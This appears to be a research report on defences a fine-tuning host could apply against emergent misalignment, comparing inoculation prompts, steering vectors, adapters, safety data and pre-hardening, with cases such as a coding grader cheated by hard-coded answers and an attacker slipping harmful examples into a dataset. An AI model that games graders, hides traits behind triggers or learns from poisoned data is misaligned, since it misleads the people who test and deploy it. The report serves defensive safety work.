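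Combining methods may leave fewer triggers. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests adding examples in which a model reports on itself, using GPT-4.1 and the dataset of odd tastes. These examples prevented more misalignment than ordinary harmless ones. When the researchers combined them with an inoculation prompt, less misalignment returned under related prompts, such as one telling the model that it has no rules.

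## What a host could apply without knowing the customer's purpose

A host can apply a defence to every job only if the defence works with the information and access the host has. What the host can see and change depends on how its service is built, and hosted fine-tuning changed a good deal in 2026.

### Hosted fine-tuning in late 2026

OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service, which several of the experiments used. In May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July from those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until early January, and can use their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying model. For many of them that will be soon, since TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists January 14, 2027 as the retirement date for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

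OpenAI seems to have stopped offering training with a customer's grader. It supported this only for o4-mini, a reasoning model, which shut down on October 23, 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

Other companies still offer both kinds of training. In spring 2026, Microsoft's Foundry platform listed supervised fine-tuning for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions, and grader-based training for o4-mini and GPT-5. The GPT-5 option became generally available in May, though Microsoft restricts who can use it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses customers' graders to train its own closed model, Nova 2 Lite, according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. Businesses can also fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, according to the software vendor Tessl (2026).

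### What the host sees

The host's computers read the customer's whole training file, and in grader-based training they also produce every response and receive every score. Microsoft shows customers the prompts, responses and grades at each checkpoint, partly to help them catch reward hacking early.

The grader may be less visible to the host. At OpenAI, the customer sent the grader's full configuration with the job. On Bedrock, the customer can write the grader as a function that runs on AWS's Lambda service. The permission described in AWS's *Access and security for Amazon Nova models* lets Bedrock call that function and get a score, but not read its code. A customer can also give a judge model written criteria, which are easier to inspect.

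Customers choose the system prompt, both in the training data and after training. A sample record in AWS's *Prepare data for Amazon Nova models* starts with a system prompt for a math tutor, but the customer can send the trained model any other prompt. Bedrock customers can also train on logs of their earlier requests, so the training file may already contain the prompt they use in their product.

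A program can process a file without revealing it to the host's staff. According to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Microsoft runs its safety checks in private workspaces and keeps only the verdict. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) note in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* that privacy rules and contracts may prevent a provider from inspecting all its customers' data. A default defence would therefore have to run without anyone reading the file.

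OpenAI's automatic screening covers test files as well as training files. For the GPT-4 models covered by its safety page, Microsoft checks the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training, and the job fails if it finds any above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful. Customers can't change the thresholds. Neither of Microsoft's checks is designed to find sycophancy or hard-coded answers.

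No host appears to have announced using inoculation prompts, steering vectors or trait adapters on customers' fine-tuning jobs. Anthropic's published statements about inoculation are about its own training.

### What each method requires

The table covers the methods a host might consider, including two from the study by Kaczér and colleagues that don't add the undesired trait.

| Method | What the host must know | What it must control | Added cost | Effect on clean data |
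|---|---|---|---|---|
| General prompt about malice | Nothing about the file | Training prompts | Almost none | Little loss in small tests |
| Prompt naming a specific trait | The trait | Training prompts | Writing and testing the prompt | Little loss in small tests |
| Inoculating only the bad examples | The trait, labels and part of the purpose | Training prompts, data | Labelling | None if the labels are right |
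| Malice vector | Nothing about the file | Forward pass | Under one GPU-hour per base model | Knowledge intact, other traits may shift |
| Frozen malice adapter | Nothing about the file | Forward pass | One extra adapter per base model | Uncertain, may weaken the desired trait |
| Good and bad tags | A label for every example | Prompts in training and in use | Labelling | Model may come to need the tag |
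| Context distillation after training | The trait | Data, loss | A second training run per customer | Answers may become shorter and more cautious |
| Added safety data | Nothing about the file | Data | About 5% more training | No clear loss in tests |
| KL penalty | Nothing about the file | Loss | Very little | Can block unusual tasks |

"Nothing about the file" means only that the host could run the method without looking at the file. A host that uses a prompt, vector or adapter for malice is still assuming that the customer doesn't want malice.

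Prompts are the easiest to add, because the host can insert a sentence into each example before training starts. A ten-word prompt adds perhaps 5% to the length of a 300-token example. The evidence on clean data comes from tests by Wichers and colleagues and from the invented arithmetic of Kaczér and colleagues. None of the examples in either case had a customer's own system prompt. A prompt for a specific trait takes more work, because the host should first check that it makes the original model show the trait.

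To inoculate only the bad examples, the host needs labels and some idea of the customer's purpose, because the remaining examples have to show what the customer wants. If the file is clean and the labels are right, no example gets the prompt and training proceeds as usual. Microsoft also trains GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. These pairs serve as partial labels, since the host can see which answer is worse but not what is wrong with it.

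A vector or adapter takes some preparation, but the host can reuse it for every job on the same base model. The vector's entry for clean data is based on tests in which models kept their general knowledge and became less sycophantic. The adapter's entry is mostly inferred from those tests and from Africa and Holmes's comparison, in which the basic version removed nearly all of a desired trait.

In conditional training, the host can add the good tag to each request because the host serves the model, but it would be changing the customer's prompt without being asked. If the training file is clean, every example would carry the good tag, and the model might do worse if the tag were missing.

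To distill a prompt into the finished model, a host must name the trait, have realistic requests and do another training run. The logs that some Bedrock customers train on could supply the requests. Safety data and the KL penalty require none of this, but the penalty prevented the model from learning altered arithmetic, which is a serious fault when customers pay the host to change a model.

### A coding grader that can be cheated

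Suppose an insurer wants a model to write functions that handle dates. Each prompt shows five tests, and the grader gives one point if the function passes all five. The model can earn the point by writing a function that hard-codes the five expected dates.

A general prompt about malice would probably do little to prevent this. In Tan and colleagues' supervised experiments, models inoculated with such a prompt still committed the hacks in their training data. In reinforcement learning, the prompt might also lead the model to write deliberately broken code, which would earn no reward and slow its learning. The vector could be worse, because it stopped a small model from improving at mathematics. Either the prompt or the vector might limit broader misalignment, but the prompts that did so in Anthropic's experiments presented hacking as acceptable rather than asking for malice.

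The host would do better to reveal and reward only three of the tests and keep two hidden. If 96% of responses pass the three rewarded tests and 60% pass the two hidden ones, at least 36% pass the rewarded tests but fail a hidden one. The host can measure this without knowing anything about the insurer's business. Rewarding the hidden tests too would remove much of the incentive to cheat.

The usual warning signs would miss the problem. AWS advises customers to look for training rewards that rise while validation rewards fall, which wouldn't happen here because validation uses the same grader. A model that has learned to copy the expected dates from the prompt gets full marks on new problems too. A host that can only call the customer's function can't divide the tests itself, so it has to ask the customer to do it.

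If nobody can improve the grader, the host could add an instruction that passing the tests is the only goal, without needing to know the loophole. Such instructions kept hacking from spreading into broader misalignment in some experiments but not in others, and the model may start hacking sooner. The customer's purpose matters less here than in the next two cases, because almost nobody wants date functions that work for only five dates, except a researcher who studies reward hacking.

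### A cruel game character

A game studio uploads 3,000 lines for the Warden, a prison governor who mocks and threatens the player. On a scale from 0 to 100, suppose the lines score 80 for cruelty and the original model scores 5. The host adds its malicious prompt, which raises the original model's score to 75. According to Wichers and colleagues' formula, with the whole change carrying over (k = 1), the finished model without the host's prompt scores

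5 + (80 − 75) = 10

The studio paid for 80. A malice vector would have much the same effect and might also remove some of the Warden's accent and catchphrases, since Grant and colleagues found that steering against malice also weakened capitalisation.

In the game, the studio's own system prompt describes the Warden as a cruel governor. This is close enough to the host's malicious prompt that it may act as a trigger and bring back much of the cruelty. The studio could then get a usable villain by accident. But triggers can also bring back broader misalignment, so a player who stops playing and asks the Warden about a real illness might get a dangerous answer.

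If the training examples already include the studio's description of the Warden, that description works like an inoculation prompt that stays in place after training. It gives the model a reason for the cruelty and ties the cruelty to the character. The host should probably leave the description alone and, before release, check how the model behaves without it and how the model answers serious questions with it. Safety data may help when the description is absent but not necessarily when it is present, as tests of the models trained on a mixture of insecure code and helpful answers showed.

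On Microsoft's platform, the Warden might never reach that stage. A character who belittles the player could pass the checks, but one who describes torture could fail the data check or the later test of the model, because both measure content that the studio wants in a villain's speech.

### A classifier for toxic text

A forum wants a model that reads a comment and answers "toxic" or "acceptable". Of its 1,000 training comments, 400 are toxic, but the answers the model is trained to give contain no abuse.

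When the loss includes only the response, as it did at OpenAI, the model isn't directly trained to write abuse, so the malicious prompt and vector have little to prevent. They could help if the host also includes the input in the loss, because the model then learns to predict the abusive comments. But a model told to be malicious might call abusive comments acceptable. Training would push against that error, and the classifier might then flag too much once the host removed the malicious prompt. Nobody seems to have tested this, but comparing error rates with and without the defence would be an easy check.

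Conditional training could ruin the customer's classifier. Suppose the host's automatic scorer scores each whole record and puts the bad tag on the 400 that contain abuse, all of which have the answer "toxic". The other 600 get the good tag, and all have the answer "acceptable". The model can learn to answer "acceptable" whenever it sees the good tag, whatever the comment says. If it does, the classifier will approve every comment once the host adds the good tag to every request. Inoculating only the flagged records has the same flaw, because every record without the inoculation prompt would have the answer "acceptable".

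A scorer that read only the answers would avoid this. Screening has a similar weakness. Microsoft's description of its data check doesn't distinguish text the model should imitate from text it should recognise, so the forum's file could fail for hate even though its purpose is to detect hate. Steering could also cause problems, because Tang and colleagues found that it can greatly change refusal behaviour, and a classifier that refuses to process posts containing slurs is useless.

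### When the customer already has a system prompt

Most inoculation experiments used a system prompt that the researchers controlled. In a hosted service, the customer's training examples may already include a system prompt, such as an instruction to be a math tutor, and the customer will probably send the same prompt with every request. The host then has to replace that prompt during training or add a sentence to it.

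Replacing the customer's prompt separates training from deployment more clearly than adding a sentence to it. But replacement also prevents the model from learning how the customer wants it to respond to that prompt, and any fixed substitute may weaken the desired trait. Adding a sentence keeps the customer's prompt, but the model then associates the bad answers with both the prompt and the added sentence, and the prompt remains in use after training. If the model learns to link an undesired trait partly to "You are a math tutor", that prompt could bring the trait back for every pupil.

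This is a prediction from the work on triggers, and the published tests don't settle how often it would happen. A host can check each job more easily than an outside researcher could, because it has the training file, the weights and often the deployed prompt. It could compute Kwon and colleagues' similarity score for the customer's prompt, then generate answers for the cases that score highest. The customer can change its prompt later, so the host would need to repeat the check from time to time.

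A steering vector avoids part of the problem, because the host can add it during training without editing any text. The customer's prompt is then the same in training and in use, and only the vector is removed afterwards. The model could still learn to associate that prompt with whatever the vector fails to suppress.

### When nobody can name the trait

A host that doesn't know what is wrong with a file could try to find out from the data. A researcher tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and six datasets. Every answer showed a desired trait, either capital letters or cited sources, and half the answers also showed malice, hallucination or sycophancy.

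The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject or style. It has six steps:

1. Have the original model answer the prompts in the file.
2. Run both its answers and the file's answers through the model, and find the 200 features whose average activity is most increased in the file's answers.
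3. Have GPT-4.1-mini describe each feature from texts that activate it strongly.
4. Discard the features that the desired trait or ordinary helpful behaviour would explain.
5. Have GPT-4.1-mini write one inoculation prompt based on the features that remain.
6. For each example, take the ten features that differ most from the original model's answer. Add the prompt if at least three of them are among the suspicious ones.

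In most of the datasets, these prompts suppressed the trait in the data about as well as a hand-written prompt on every example. Training on one bad trait often raised others too, and the generated prompts did little to prevent this. This is probably because the method compares answers written before any fine-tuning, so it can detect malice already in the training data but not a tendency to hallucinate that the model develops only by training on that data. For emergent misalignment, the host most needs to prevent traits that develop only through training.

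Step 4 is an even bigger obstacle for a host. The researcher knew that capitals or citations were the desired trait and could discard the features for them. A host that doesn't know the purpose can't do this. In the Warden's lines, cruelty would be among the most suspicious features, and the method would produce a good prompt for removing it. So the method requires knowing the desired trait instead of the undesired one.

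The results are preliminary. The researcher trained one model per condition, tested each trait with 20 questions and chose the thresholds in step 6 by hand. The analysis also runs the whole file through the model three times. A simpler alternative, in which GPT-4.1-mini read the file and flagged suspicious examples, had results for only one dataset.

Three of the other findings are useful to a host:

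- When the trait was known, inoculating only the bad half preserved more of the capitalisation than inoculating every example. It made almost no difference for cited sources.
- Prompts and flags made with Qwen also reduced the trait in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma 3 4B, though not its spread to others. A host might therefore analyse a file with a small model before training a larger one.
- Irrelevant prompts seemed to protect the model under its default system prompt, but less so under a different one. Real inoculation prompts protected it under both.

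### Asking the customer

The simplest way to learn the purpose is to ask the customer. A short form could ask what the model should do, what in the file it shouldn't copy, and which system prompt it will be deployed with. The studio would answer that the Warden should be cruel to players, and the forum would answer that its abusive comments are there for the model to recognise. These answers would also make step 4 possible and let a host write a specific inoculation prompt instead of a general one.

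Some customers don't know the answers. The firm with a careless archive would ask for a helpful coding model and wouldn't mention security holes, because it doesn't know they are there. Its stated purpose is still useful, because if a scan finds insecure code in a file meant for ordinary programming, the host can ask whether it belongs there. The host wouldn't need to ask about the same finding in the security team's file.

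Other customers may lie. Akram and colleagues describe an attacker who mixes a few harmful examples into an ordinary dataset, so that the finished model performs its stated task and also answers harmful requests. Asking customers about their purpose can't stop this, so their answers should affect which defence the host uses but not whether it screens the file or tests the model.

An opt-out works only for customers who know the defence is there and can recognise that it conflicts with their product. If the host adds a malice vector silently, the studio will see a bland villain and may blame its own writing. The host should disclose the defence, and it could train a second adapter without it when a customer suspects a problem. Comparing the two adapters would show what the defence removed, though it would double the training for that job. A model trained after an opt-out needs more testing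 than the others because it lacks the host's default protection.

### Preparing the base model

A host could also try to make its model more resistant to unwanted traits before any customer's data arrive. It would then not need to edit prompts or change the training run, and it could give every customer the same model.

Akram and colleagues combined two existing methods of this kind, called Vaccine and Booster. Both operate while the host trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Vaccine adds a small vector to the activations at the attention layers:

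h′ = h + ρ · g/‖g‖

Here g is the gradient of the refusal loss and ρ is the size of the shift. Unlike a persona vector, which has a fixed direction, this vector points in whichever direction damages the refusals most, so the model has to learn refusals that survive the shift.

Booster simulates an attack. It takes one small training step on harmful answers, which changes the weights from θ to θ̃, and measures how much this lowers the loss on those answers. The model then trains on approximately

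L_safe(θ) + λ · [L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ̃)]

The bracketed term is 1.0 if the simulated step cuts the harmful loss from 3.0 to 2.0, but only 0.1 if the step cuts it from 3.0 to 2.9. Training the model to keep this term small should make it learn harmful answers slowly. The combined method takes about four times as much computation per step as ordinary safety training, but the host only has to do this training once.

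After fine-tuning on a file that contained harmful examples, Llama-2-7B prepared with both methods produced the least harmful text, with an average score of 0.315 from OpenAI's moderation tool. A version with only Booster's part refused the most requests, five of the ten test prompts. Ten prompts is a small sample, and each setting was run only once. The tests concern harmful requests, and a model that keeps refusing them could still learn sycophancy or become misaligned in other ways.

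A host could also prepare the model during pretraining, using data chosen to encourage good behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested whether this interferes with a later inoculation prompt. Before inoculation, the specially pretrained models were about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the pretraining by itself gave little or no protection in this test.

The test did show that the two can be combined. The researchers used an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a chosen margin. At three prompt strengths, inoculation's effect on the specially pretrained models was within 3 percentage points of its effect on the ordinary one. That margin is fairly wide when there are only about 7 points of misalignment to remove. This hardly matters for the strong prompt, which removed nearly all the misalignment in every model, but a weaker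 prompt could have lost a good part of its effect and still passed.

A host that inoculates therefore has no reason to avoid such pretraining, but there is no evidence here that the pretraining could replace inoculation. Other attempts to prepare a model in advance were no more encouraging. Documents that approved of reward hacking made later training worse, and most of the distilled safety behaviour that Shang and colleagues tested wore off during training on mathematics.

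### A ranking for unknown purposes

For supervised jobs about which the host knows nothing, the methods rank roughly as follows:

1. **Added safety data.** It suppressed most of the general misalignment on both sizes of Qwen model, left the narrow task almost intact and doesn't assume that malice is unwanted. The Warden would keep most of his cruelty and the forum its classifier.
2. **A malice vector, with disclosure and an opt-out.** It suppressed more misalignment and left answers more coherent, but it also blocked much of the harmful advice that the files were meant to teach. The host needs to test refusals and choose the strength for each base model.
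3. **A general prompt about malice.** It costs almost nothing, but its protection varied more between models, and it leaves triggers that may resemble a customer's own prompt.
4. **A frozen malice adapter.** It may leave fewer triggers than a prompt, but the tests so far don't show what it does to a wide range of harmless jobs. The gated versions deserve such a test first.
5. **The KL penalty.** It needs no information, but it can prevent a customer from getting the change it ordered.

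The least certain part of this ranking is whether the vector or the prompt should come higher. Prompts worked far better than steering on one Llama model, so a host should compare the two on its own models. Whether safety data should rank first also depends on what the host wants to prevent. Safety data limit the spread of a bad habit but don't remove the habit itself, so the careless firm would still get a model that writes insecure code.

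Tags, selective inoculation and distillation aren't in the list because the host can't apply them without labels or a named trait. If the customer supplies these, inoculating only the bad examples becomes the best first choice for a mixed file, provided that the remaining examples show the whole desired trait and vary in their answers, which the forum's would not. If every example is bad and the trait has a clear name, a specific prompt is the easiest thing to try. A vector or adapter suits traits that the model won't show on request.

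In grader-based training, the host should first repair the grader and use hidden tests to measure how much cheating remains. It can also add safety data, although no experiment has shown that this prevents misalignment when the grader is flawed. If the grader can't be repaired, a prompt that permits hacking is a reasonable backup. The host should not use a malice vector unless it has tested that vector in reinforcement learning on the same model.
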